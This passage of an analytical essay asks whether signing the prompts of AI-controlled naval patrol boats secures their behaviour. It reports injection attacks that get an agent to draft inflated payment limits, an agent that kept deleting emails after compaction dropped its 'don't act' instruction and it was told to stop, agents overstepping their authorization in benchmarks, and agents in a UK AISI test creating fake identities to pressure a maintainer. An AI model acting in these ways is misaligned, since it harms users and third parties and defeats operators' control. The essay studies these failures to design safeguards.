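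Corrupting the agent's context before signing was one of the eight. Its score combines a general severity rating of 8.3 with a rating of 6.5 for risks specific to agents, such as tool use and autonomy:

0.97 × (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 ≈ 7.2

The factor 0.97 reflects that the attacks were demonstrations, not known crimes. The ratings involve judgment, so the score is useful for ranking threats but does not give the probability of an attack.

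One demonstration uses AP2's mode for absent users, in which the user signs limits before any cart exists and then leaves. The agent later signs the final records with its own key, and the other parties check that those records stay within the limits.

In the demonstration, the user wants one camera for at most $50. A part of the agent is supposed to warn the user about any higher limit, but an earlier update has loosened its instructions. The merchant's catalog gives a plausible reason to allow a margin above $50, and the agent drafts a limit of $80 with no restriction on who receives the money. The user sees no warning and signs. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid.

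The boats' mission file could have the same weakness. If staff ashore use a language model to draft the file from intelligence reports, a false report can change the limits before the officials see them. The boats would verify the signature on the finished file, but that check doesn't cover how the staff produced the text.

### How often injected instructions succeed

Commands hidden in outside text now succeed much less often against the best models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack on browser agents succeeded in the 129 scenarios Anthropic used to test Claude Opus 5. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

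In OpenAI's tests, the success rate of attacks depended strongly on how they reached the model. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that arrived directly through chat. Attacks in content that an agent processed during its work had an average success rate of 3.77%, about 75 times as high.

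The boats would receive nearly everything by the second route. If each hostile message had a 3.77% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 messages succeeded would be

1 − (1 − 0.0377)⁵⁰ ≈ 85%

Real attempts are not independent. An enemy that captured a boat could try many wordings of a message on its model and save the best one for battle. The other nineteen boats run the same model, so a message that worked on one would probably work on most of them.

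The navy can reduce this risk by having the boats accept only signed orders. The boats would still have to process unsigned messages, because a fishing crew in trouble has no navy key, and any of those messages could contain an injected instruction. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable and advises designers to limit the damage it can do. He adds that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk, which designers of armed boats would have to consider seriously.

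### Losing the original instruction

A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, a limit called its context window. When a long task approaches this limit, the agent's software usually has a model summarize the work so far, then continues from the summary without the original text. Developers call this compaction. An instruction that the summary leaves out no longer affects the model's output.

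This probably explains an incident in February 2026 involving Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Yue asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete. She also told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to her post about the incident, which Willison (2026) quotes. The agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue sent it three messages within about two minutes telling it to stop, but it continued, and she had to run to the computer hosting it to shut it down.

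Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that it deleted hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

Yue had used the same workflow on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. She said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction, but nobody has shown that this was the cause. When another user suggested that leftover instructions to "be proactive" had caused the problem, Yue replied that she had deleted all she could find but might have missed something. Compaction of an earlier instruction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after it received new messages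 to stop.

A controlled experiment makes her explanation more plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b a similar task, with an instruction not to act until told to. Their software compacted the context when it exceeded 100,000 tokens, and the agent then received a scripted request to continue, which did not permit any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did so afterward in 30 of them.

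The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those (8%), and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the instruction (37%). When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions out of 100. In at least one session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, which might explain why repeating the instruction did not prevent every deletion.

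In wider tests by Wang and colleagues, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. More instructions survived in shorter contexts, including about 90% in one set of 10,000-token conversations. This fits Yue's experience with the small inbox, and it means a short rehearsal can miss the problem.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models tasks with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke the rule while it was in view. After compaction, which replaced the earlier context with a summary, the models broke it in 30% of trials on average, from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Chen also had some models continue from summaries written by other models. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of trials with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's. So the model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts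 on it.

Where the rule was placed also made a large difference. Violations did not increase when the rule was in a system message that the software did not compact. They rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool.

Salle and colleagues found the same problem in stronger models on realistic work. They gave the models programming tasks with three rules against cheating. After the first compaction, the summary lacked about one of the three rules on average, and after the tenth it lacked about two. In records of real users' sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. For the two models with the largest context windows, earlier and more frequent compaction barely changed task scores. A test that measures only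 task completion could therefore miss the loss of a rule.

On a boat, the order to keep vessels out of the zone describes the task. The orders to warn first, and to use force only against hostile vessels, limit how the boat carries it out. A summary would be more likely to keep the task and lose the limits. The mission file would still be on the boat's disk with a valid signature, but p would have dropped out of the formula:

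a ~ P(a | W, R, ĉ)

Here ĉ is the summary that replaces both the file and the earlier context.

A fairly simple remedy is for the software to keep the mission file out of compaction and put the verified text back after every summary. Chen tested a method like this, which added about 47 tokens, and violations returned to zero for all seven models. The remedy also has to cover later orders. If headquarters radios a boat to hold fire until a hospital ship has passed, that order arrives as an ordinary message, and the next summary may omit it.

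### Responsiveness as the reason to use such a system

A supporter of the boats could answer that the navy wants their actions to depend on the situation, because the officials cannot foresee every vessel. A boat that did the same thing whatever it met would be no better than one following the signed rudder command, and would treat a crew with a dead engine like an attacker. Similarly, AP2 has a mode for absent users because the agent has to respond to prices and stock that nobody knows when the user signs.

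This answer is correct, so making the model ignore its surroundings can't be a general solution. Designers can guard against injected instructions and lost instructions without giving up anything useful, but guarding against false facts involves a trade-off, because a boat that responds less to false reports also responds less to true ones.

Suppose the boats receive 1,000 messages about engine failure from vessels approaching the zone, and 950 are true. If the boats hold back after 99% of the messages, regardless of which are true, they act against about 10 vessels in distress and let about 50 impostors through. If they hold back after only 80%, they stop 10 of the 50 impostors but also act against 190 vessels in distress.

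Independent evidence eases this trade-off. If a camera can usually show whether an engine is running, the boats can hold back for most true messages and stop most impostors. Without that evidence, in fog or darkness, the officials would have to choose which of the two errors they preferred.

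## How a model interprets instructions that leave something open

Suppose the weather clears, and a camera shows that the approaching vessel's engine is running. The vessel has also ignored two warnings. The navy's boat now has accurate information, but the mission file still doesn't determine what the boat does next, because the file allows force only against vessels showing "hostile intent" and doesn't define the term.

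An instruction is underspecified in a situation when several courses of action fit its words. The mission file may rule out some actions, such as ramming a vessel without warning, and leave several others open. In the formula a ~ P(a | W, R, p, c), the signed text p does not determine which of the open actions the model takes. Their probabilities depend largely on the weights W, so two models with different weights can follow the same file and act differently.

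*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes GPT-4 controlling an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Passengers had mentioned a strict lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple who seemed unaware of it asked for the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the elevator for their safety. After the researchers told it that time had passed, it let them out on the ground that further confinement might do more harm than good. Either choice is defensible under the wording of the law.

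### How training selects a reading

A model first learns from a very large collection of text, in which a phrase like "hostile intent" has somewhat different meanings in legal manuals, news reports and novels. Developers then train it further toward behavior they prefer. One method for this, which He and colleagues examine, is Constitutional AI, which starts from a written list of principles. A copy of the model criticizes draft answers against a randomly chosen principle, and the model revises them. Later, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and training rewards the kind of answer it picks.

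Both steps depend on how the judging model interprets the principle. "Minimize harm" might cover only physical injury in one comparison and damage to someone's reputation in the next. The interpretation it applies most often shapes the weights, although nobody wrote it down or approved it.

### Three readings of "hostile intent"

Trained soldiers also disagree about this phrase. The US standing rules of engagement, issued by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, give unit commanders the "inherent right and obligation" to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A commander who waits too long can therefore fail in a duty. Drawing on more than 75 interviews, *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) found large differences in how American, British, French and German forces applied such rules in Afghanistan.

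Here are three readings along the same range, applied to the boats:

| Reading of "hostile intent" | A crew aims a rocket launcher at the boat | A speedboat ignores two warnings and heads straight for the boat, with no weapon in sight | A fishing crew outside the zone watches the boat and talks on a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: an attack has begun or is about to | Use force | Move away and warn again | Keep watching |
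| Middle: conduct resembles an attack and continues after warnings | Use force | Use force | Report the crew |
| Broad: conduct could help someone else attack | Use force | Use force | Use force |

Every reading leads to the same action for the rocket launcher, so the phrase settles some cases. For the other two vessels, the action depends on which reading the model uses.

Real forces have come close to both ends of this range. Most European countries base a soldier's right to self-defense on domestic law, which leads to a narrow reading. One British soldier told Gaston that this created "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". At the other extreme, some units were at times allowed to fire on people they suspected of passing on information for an attack, even if they saw only someone talking on a phone. A French commander described a shepherd who was clearly reporting a convoy's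 position by phone. He called this a hostile act but said that he would not have ordered his troops to fire and that many other forces would have.

Broad readings have led soldiers to kill civilians. American soldiers in Helmand shot a man who was crossing a river with a yellow plastic can, because bomb makers used such cans. He was unarmed and carried no bomb materials. Gaston cites a US Defense Department study that found that mistaken perceptions of hostile intent were a leading cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Navies have the same difficulty when they take on police work. Khurana (2026), in *A void and a challenge*, sees a "serious legal void" where the opponent wears no uniform and the surroundings look harmless.

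The officials could define the term in the mission file. They might write that a vessel shows hostile intent if its crew points a weapon at a boat, or if it approaches within 300 meters at more than 20 knots after two warnings. This would make the boats more predictable, but some of their errors would be predictable too. For example, a crew rushing an injured person to port would also meet the second condition. An American commander told Gaston about cases in which soldiers at a checkpoint followed their rules and fired on a speeding car, then learned that it was taking a pregnant woman to a hospital. As He and colleagues note, lawmakers face the same choice between rigid rules and flexible standards, and flexible standards work best where institutions exist to correct misreadings.

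### Measuring how models fill the gaps

He and colleagues asked five models with public weights to judge whether answers in real chat conversations complied with 56 rules, which they had adapted from Anthropic's published principles for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of these rules, including one to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of the conversations.

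They measured disagreement by entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of judges who reach verdict y. With base-2 logarithms, D is 0 if all five agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two.

The researchers had each model judge every case three times: without guidance, with an instruction to read the rule narrowly, and with an instruction to read it broadly. They kept the cases where the two instructions led to opposite verdicts and checked which verdict matched the unguided one. All five models favored broad readings on average, but for a few rules, such as one against offending non-Western cultural traditions, most models favored narrow ones. An official can't assume that a general preference for broad readings makes a model cautious, because a broad reading of "hostile intent" would mean more force, even though a broad reading of "warn" might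 mean more patience.

Telling the models how to interpret a rule usually reduced disagreement. The researchers tried 12 instructions based on principles that judges use, on the five rules with the most disagreement. Some rules improved with many of the instructions and others with only a few. A second method is to rewrite the rules themselves. He and colleagues state its aim as

C* = argmin_C [ max_s D_C(s) + λΩ(C) ]

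D_C(s) is the disagreement that rules C cause in situation s, Ω(C) is a penalty for undesirable texts, such as very long ones, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Apart from the penalty, the best rules are those that cause the least disagreement in their most disputed situation. The navy could test drafts of the mission file this way before signing one. The test would find disputes only in situations that the testers thought to include, and several models could produce the same reading even though the officials would reject it.

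Models can also respond differently while following the same guidelines. In one test from *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to build a gun from household items, as their guidelines required, but only some went on to suggest other means of self-defense.

Tests with military scenarios show larger differences between models, although these may reflect differences in knowledge and reasoning as well as in interpretation. In the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, the models' answers differed most on escalation and least on whether a country should acquire nuclear weapons. Of all the models, Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, but it also chose no escalation most often, in 58% of its escalation answers. Claude never chose nuclear use, and Llama recommended conventional force most often,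 at 26%.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three older models. All three attacked civilian objects, but Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945. The leading commercial models mostly complied with the law of war, while small models suited to field equipment violated it in up to nearly 70% of cases. Having models write out their reasoning first greatly reduced inadvertent violations. A boat with a modest onboard computer might have to use a small model, and time pressure could cut its reasoning short.

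### Instructions that conflict

The boats' orders are to keep vessels out of a zone and to warn a vessel before doing anything else. If a speedboat is five seconds from the zone and a warning takes ten, the boats can't follow both orders. The file has no rule for which order takes priority, but the model will still produce some action.

Courts have established ways to handle such conflicts. In the United States, federal law prevails over conflicting state law, and judges follow earlier rulings. If two provisions adopted at the same time truly contradict each other, under one traditional principle neither takes effect. Model training includes little of this, according to He and colleagues, even though a model's principles may combine maximum helpfulness with caution. The officials could settle conflicts between orders in the mission file by ranking those orders, but the model would still have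 to decide whether a given situation involved a conflict.

### How often agents exceed their authority

An instruction can also leave open how far a task extends. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents go beyond what a user has authorized. Its opening example resembles Summer Yue's case, except that the agent deletes only promotional emails and nothing of value is lost. This agent would pass most safety tests, because they check for harm.

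The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, began with 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped. They described each one by an "authorization contract" with three parts:

A = (I, C, O)

I is the user's instruction, C lists the results that count as completing the task, and O lists the actions the user did not authorize. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. An agent that posts the user's code there from the user's account and then reports the correct fix completes the task but also takes an action in O.

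By changing the setting, the stakes or the kind of pressure on the agent, the team expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks in ten fields, including finance, health care and law. The agent could always complete the task without overstepping, and nothing technical stopped it from overstepping. Some of the pressure came from the instructions themselves, in five forms that the boats could also meet:

| Type of instruction | Example from the boats |
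|---|---|
| Vague scope | "Secure the area" doesn't say how far outside the zone a boat may pursue a vessel |
| Phrase with two meanings | "Stop the vessel" could mean signaling it to stop or disabling its engine |
| Outdated order | An order to let a ferry through is still in the record after the service has ended |
| Goals without a ranking | A boat is told to intercept quickly and also to save fuel |
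| Conflicting permissions | A standing setting forbids the water cannon, and today's order calls for it |

The team ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the results, and a human reviewer agreed with its judgments about overstepping in 97 of 100 runs.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high reasoning effort in the same agent program. The rate was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so completing the task was no sign that the agent had stayed within its authority. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, but it lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 17.0% to 13.9% and raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 16.2% to 19.6%.

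In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than when someone had planted a malicious instruction (17.6%). A navy that blocked every injected message would therefore still see much of this overstepping. Agents also ran 30 of the tasks three times under each of the 24 combinations of model, effort level and program, which gave 720 sets of three runs. The agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of these sets, and completed the task within bounds all three times in only 63.6%.

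These rates don't apply to everyday use, because the researchers built the tasks from situations where agents had already gone wrong. The rate in ordinary work is probably lower, although the judge counted only actions listed in advance and could miss others. Each run was also limited to 35 steps, far fewer than a boat would take on a patrol.

One of the three disagreements between the human reviewer and the judging model was about how to interpret an instruction. A user had asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances, and the AI agent also sent the cities, venues and ticket types. The reviewer thought the extra details went beyond the instruction, while the judging model classified them as useful context.

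Scope can matter even in a simple cleanup. In one example from *Overeager Coding Agents*, a study summarized in SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Claude Code removed every file it could see, including the only copy of a set of working credentials.

### The AI Security Institute incident

A tool can also allow far more than its owner intended. In July 2026, this led to an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The AI agents' task was to solve a cybersecurity challenge inside a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had given the agents open internet access to download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities.

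In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

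AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the internet this way, because such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training. The agents were allowed to use the internet for one purpose but were technically able to use it for others. If an official had signed the prompt, the signature would have been valid in all 122 runs.

An error in the setup made the problem worse, because in some runs the prompt wrongly led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI warns that it saw only a few events under very specific conditions, and that it is not yet certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

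Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that nobody was monitoring the agents in AISI's failure or in earlier incidents at AI companies. AISI is now adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

### Signing requirements that a model has extracted

One response to vague requests is to turn them into precise requirements and sign those. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, tested this on invented office tasks, such as granting computer access or approving payments. Each task had three settings to choose, two mandatory requirements, some preferences, and a withdrawn draft that looked like a rule. The system worked in four steps:

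1. One model read the request and wrote down each mandatory requirement as an exact quotation, together with a formula that software could check. For example, "the two budgets together must not exceed 5" could become x + y ≤ 5.
2. Ordinary code dropped any item whose quotation was not in the request or whose formula was invalid, and then signed the list.
3. Software verified the signature. Two worker models then proposed values, and another model combined them into a decision.
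4. Software checked the decision against every formula. If one failed, the last model had one more try, after which the system refused to act.

Chen and colleagues called a result unsafe if the system carried out a decision that broke a requirement in the original request. They compared the signed list with an unsigned list of requirements that no software checked. With the small model Qwen3-8B, signing and checking cut unsafe results from 69.4% to 9.0% on average across three attacks.

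The signature helped against only one of the three attacks, in which an attacker altered the list on its way between models. The signed list led to no unsafe results because the altered list failed verification. The plain list led to unsafe results in 91.7% of runs. An unsigned list with the same formula checks as the signed one did so in 79.2%, because the software checked the decision against the attacker's formula. The other two attacks did not change the list; one gave a worker a false "policy lookup", and the other told the last model that a requirement was only advisory. Signed and unsigned lists with formula checks did equally well against these, with unsafe results in 14.6% and 12.5% of runs, so all the benefit there came from checking the formulas.

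Much of the improvement also came from refusing to act. When an attacker altered the list, the system with the signed list refused nearly every time. With no attacker, it still refused in 39.6% of runs and produced correct results in 43.8%, the same rate as with the plain list.

Even with no attacker, 14.6% of Qwen3-8B's results were unsafe. The unsafe results fell to zero when the researchers supplied a correct list of requirements, so the model's interpretation of the request had caused them. Of the 139 items the model extracted as mandatory that passed the code's checks, 54 were only preferences. Treating preferences as mandatory mainly caused needless refusals, while missing or wrong requirements let unsafe decisions through.

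The researchers then attacked this step directly. They added one line to the request before the first model read it, which withdrew a requirement, changed it, or told the model to leave it out. Unsafe results with the signed list rose from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, and much more for the other models:

| Model | Tasks | No attack, plain list | No attack, signed list | List altered in transit, plain list | Line added before signing, signed list |
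|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48 | 56.2% | 14.6% | 91.7% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36 | 2.8% | 11.1% | 83.3% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 36 | 8.3% | 16.7% | 100% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 12 | 0% | 8.3% | 58.3% | 75.0% |

Every unsafe result in the last column came from a validly signed list that was already wrong when the software signed it. Altering the signed list in transit never led to an unsafe result with any of the models. But with no attack, three of the four models did slightly better with the plain list. For those three, the method protected against tampering but introduced new mistakes in writing the list. The model gpt-oss-20b produced no usable list in 22.2% of its tasks.

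After seeing these results, Chen and colleagues wrote further checks to run before signing. The most important one looked for sentences in the request with words such as "must" that no item on the list covered. Applied to the recorded runs of the first three models, the checks blocked every unsafe result from the added line. They also refused ordinary requests:

| Model | Ordinary requests refused | Change in correct results (points) |
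|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | −8.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | −2.8 |
| gemma-4-12b | 22.2% | 0.0 |

Only four of the 22 ordinary requests refused for Qwen3-8B would have ended correctly without the new checks. Seven would have ended in unsafe results, and the system had already refused or failed on the other eleven. The researchers took the word lists for these checks partly from their own attack texts, so the perfect blocking rate is a best case, and an attacker who used other words might get through. All four models were small or inexpensive, and leading models might extract requirements more accurately.

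The navy could use a model in the same way to turn an admiral's written order into limits for the mission file. Speeds, distances and areas fit this format well, but "hostile intent" doesn't, and a model expressing it as a formula would have to choose one of the readings itself. The officials would then be signing the model's interpretation of the order. Chen and colleagues recommend that a person confirm the extracted list before signing when the stakes are high, which would give the officials a chance to notice the choice.

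### Orders to people

Orders to people don't fix behavior either, and armed forces leave some decisions open on purpose. Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, but lets them decide how, because they will know more about the situation when they have to act. The US *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) describes rules of engagement as especially important when units may be unable to reach higher authority. On this view, the officials who sign the boats' mission file are doing what commanders have always done, and it is unfair to hold a signed prompt to a higher standard than a signed order.

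This objection is largely right. A mission file that tried to cover every case would be long, would still miss some, and would lose the flexibility that makes the boats useful. Gaston's interviews also show that human training doesn't produce a single reading of "hostile intent". But mission command works because of the context around the order, and the boats have only part of that context.

Officers and their subordinates study the same doctrine and train in the same exercises, so a short order can rely on much that both already know. Martins's 1994 study of the US rules, *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces*, is subtitled "A Matter of Training, Not Lawyering." A boat's model may have learned from military manuals, but a company probably trained it mainly for other work, and the officials had no part in deciding how it interprets their instructions. Gaston also describes a "learning curve"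 in Afghanistan, where experience led soldiers to curb some of the broadest readings of hostile intent. A model with fixed weights doesn't learn from a patrol in this way unless someone retrains it or revises its instructions.

A navy can run a model through thousands of versions of the same encounter and count how often the model uses force, which no commander can do with a lieutenant. The officials could therefore learn how the model interprets "hostile intent" in the tested situations more exactly than they know how their own officers interpret it.

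Asking a superior is another safeguard, and agents can do this too. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they asked, compared with 21.6% of the rest. This doesn't prove that asking prevented mistakes, since the agents may have asked more often in easier cases. In 68% of the runs where an agent both overstepped and asked something, it asked only after its first unauthorized action. On a boat, a question after firing would be too late, and an agent that had lost radio contact could not ask at all.

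Soldiers also have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and courts can punish those who obey them. Gaston found that fear of prosecution at home made many European soldiers more cautious about using force than their rules required. Developers can train a model to refuse, but it has no career or freedom to lose, and its refusals are a learned tendency like the rest of its behavior. The high violation rates that Li and colleagues measured in small models suggest that this tendency can be weak in the models most likely to fit on a boat. An overcautious model might also refuse a lawful order to defend a ship.

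The last difference is that twenty boats may share one model. Suppose all twenty meet the same kind of vessel on the same day, and an officer or the model has a 5% chance of misreading its conduct as hostile. If an officer on each boat judges independently, the chance that at least one is wrong is 64%, but the chance that all are wrong is about 1 in 10²⁶. If the boats instead run copies of a deterministic model that receive the same input, there is a 5% chance that all twenty are wrong and a 95% chance that none are. The average number of mistakes is one in both cases, but only the boats that share a model have a realistic chance of attacking twenty innocent vessels at once.

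Real officers are not fully independent, because they share training and habits, and real boats would receive slightly different inputs. The boats would still tend to make mistakes together far more often than the officers would. With a shared model, one correction repairs every boat, provided that someone finds the fault before it matters. The navy could instead spread the risk by installing several different models. Their readings would then differ most in decisions about escalation, where Jensen and colleagues found models furthest apart, and a captain approaching the zone could not know which reading the next boat would apply.

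## Signing limits on actions and enforcing them outside the model

However a boat's model interprets "hostile intent", it can affect another vessel only through the boat's controls. The navy can put ordinary software, called an authorization gate, between the model and those controls to check every proposed action against limits that the officials have signed. The model can still propose anything, but the gate blocks actions outside the limits before they reach the rudder or the water cannon.

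### An instruction, a set of limits or each action

The officials can choose what their signature covers:

| What they sign | What becomes fixed | What stays open | Cost in time | Cost in flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction, such as "keep vessels out of the zone" | The text the model receives | Every action | One signing per mission | None, since the model can respond to anything |
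| A set of permitted actions | Which actions the boat will not carry out | Which permitted action the boat takes | Longer drafting, and a new signature for each exception | The gate blocks good actions that nobody listed |
| Each proposed action | The action itself | What the model proposes, and what changes before the boat acts | A human decision every time | The boat has to wait, and needs radio contact |

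Signing each action gives the officials the most control, but it quickly becomes unworkable. Suppose every boat proposes one action a minute and an official needs 30 seconds to consider it. Twenty boats then produce 1,200 proposals an hour, and each of the three officials who must sign needs ten hours to review them. A single approval can also come too late, since a speedboat at 20 knots covers 300 meters in 29 seconds, about the time an official needs to consider one proposal.

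In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue against the compromise of requiring a signature only for the use of force. By the time a person has to approve a strike, the software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets, leaving that person few real choices. For example, if the model has steered a boat into a speedboat's path, the person may have to choose between force and a collision.

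Another option is to sign a planned sequence of steps. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for office work in which a staff member signs the start of a list of steps, and each step contains the digest of the next. One signature therefore covers all the steps and their order. The software releases one step at a time and allows a tool call only if its details fit that step. The paper reports that this cut the success rate of attacks to near zero. The design excludes agents that choose their tools as they go, so it would suit a fixed procedure on the boats, such as preparing the water cannon, but not a patrol among unknown vessels.

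### How an authorization gate works

AuthGuard-R, which Chepuri and Srivastava published in September 2026, enforces a signed set of permitted actions. The operator signs a structured mission M instead of a paragraph of text. The mission lists the robot's identity, the permitted actions, objects and regions, numerical limits, required conditions, and an expiry time. The original request stays on file to explain the mission, but the gate doesn't use it.

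From M, the gate derives a set Π_M(s, t), which contains the actions permitted when the robot and its surroundings are in state s at time t. An action a is authorized if

a ∈ Π_M(s, t)

In practice the gate runs a series of checks, and the action must pass all of them. For a boat's water cannon, the officials might sign this rule:

a ∈ Π_M(s, t) if and only if x(s) ∈ Z, k(s, v) ∈ K, w(s, v) ≥ 2 and t ≤ t_end

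Here x(s) is the boat's position and Z is the permitted area. The target is vessel v, k(s, v) is its class according to the boat's tracking system, and K is the set of permitted target classes. The number of recorded warnings is w(s, v), and t_end is the expiry time. Suppose Z is the closed zone plus a two-kilometer margin, K contains only speedboats, and the mission expires at 18:00. The gate then decides as follows:

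| Proposal to use the water cannon | Decision |
|---|---|
| 15:00, inside the area, against a speedboat with one recorded warning | Reject: too few warnings |
| 15:02, the same speedboat after a second warning | Accept |
| 15:10, the same speedboat, which the boat has followed out of the area | Reject: outside the area |
| 16:00, inside the area, against a fishing boat with two warnings | Reject: wrong target class |
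| 18:05, inside the area, against the same speedboat | Reject: mission expired |

Before these checks, a program converts the model's output into fixed fields such as action, object and destination. If a field is missing or ambiguous, the program must refuse the proposal or ask for clarification. The program also labels each value with its source. Text from a camera, a radio or the model can describe the surroundings but cannot change a signed field.

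Chepuri and Srivastava give the example of a hospital robot with a signed order to deliver medicine to Station 101. On the way, its camera picks up a notice that Station 101 has closed and that deliveries should go to Station 103. Even if the notice is true, the robot can't deliver to Station 103 until the operator signs a new mission. One gate enforces this limit, a separate safety gate checks for physical dangers such as collisions, and the robot acts only if both accept.

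The design can also combine limits with individual approvals. The gate gives each proposed action a risk score based on factors such as its force, location and effect on privacy. Low-risk actions need only the operator's signature, higher-risk actions need two approvals, and the highest-risk actions need a threshold signature. Each approval covers one action under one version of the mission, so an approval for one vessel cannot authorize force against another.

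If the model gets one attempt per decision, the probability that the boat carries out an action becomes

P_exec(a) = P(a | W, R, p, c) if a ∈ Π_M(s, t), and 0 otherwise

The remaining probability goes to doing nothing or to a fallback the officials chose. Unlike a signature on the prompt, a signature on M backed by a working gate therefore keeps the probability of every action outside the permitted set at zero, whatever the model's weights, settings or context, provided the gate has the correct state. The probabilities within the permitted set still come from the model.

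In the earlier sampling example at temperature 1, the model blocked or rammed the vessel 11.9% of the time. If the gate forbids both actions, the boat does nothing in those cases. If the model instead samples again until the gate allows an action, and refusals don't change the probabilities it samples from, the boat warns 73.1% of the time and follows 26.9% of the time.

### What tests of gates have found

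In Chepuri and Srivastava's 240 attack trials, AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 actions that departed from the mission, 23 proposed by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 86 by Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers also wrote eleven actions that were physically safe but outside the mission, and seven legitimate ones. The safety gate alone allowed all eighteen. With both gates, the system blocked only the eleven unauthorized ones.

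The tests covered only six types of attack on two modest models, and the actions were recorded in software, not carried out by a robot or simulator. Seven legitimate actions are far too few to estimate how often a gate would block useful work. The perfect score mostly confirms that the code compares proposals with the mission correctly. If the mission specifies the red container and the proposal specifies the blue one, a correct comparison always rejects the proposal.

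The designers meant to let the robot return to base only when its battery was low, but they left that condition out of the mission. In an early run, the gate accepted an unwanted return because the signed policy allowed it. Once the designers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested a gate that controlled file deletion. The October version, which corrects the first, reports 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The system's stored records carried a message authentication code, which resembles a signature but uses the same secret key to make and check it. In 750 trials, the record was forged, altered, out of date, reused or unsigned. The software rejected every one before calling a model, so these trials tested only the checking code.

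In the other 600 trials, the models could request the deletion of files in a real set of folders. In 300 of these, the software held a permission limited to one folder. The models never received the permission, so they could not copy or alter it. The gate compared the permission with the file path in each command.

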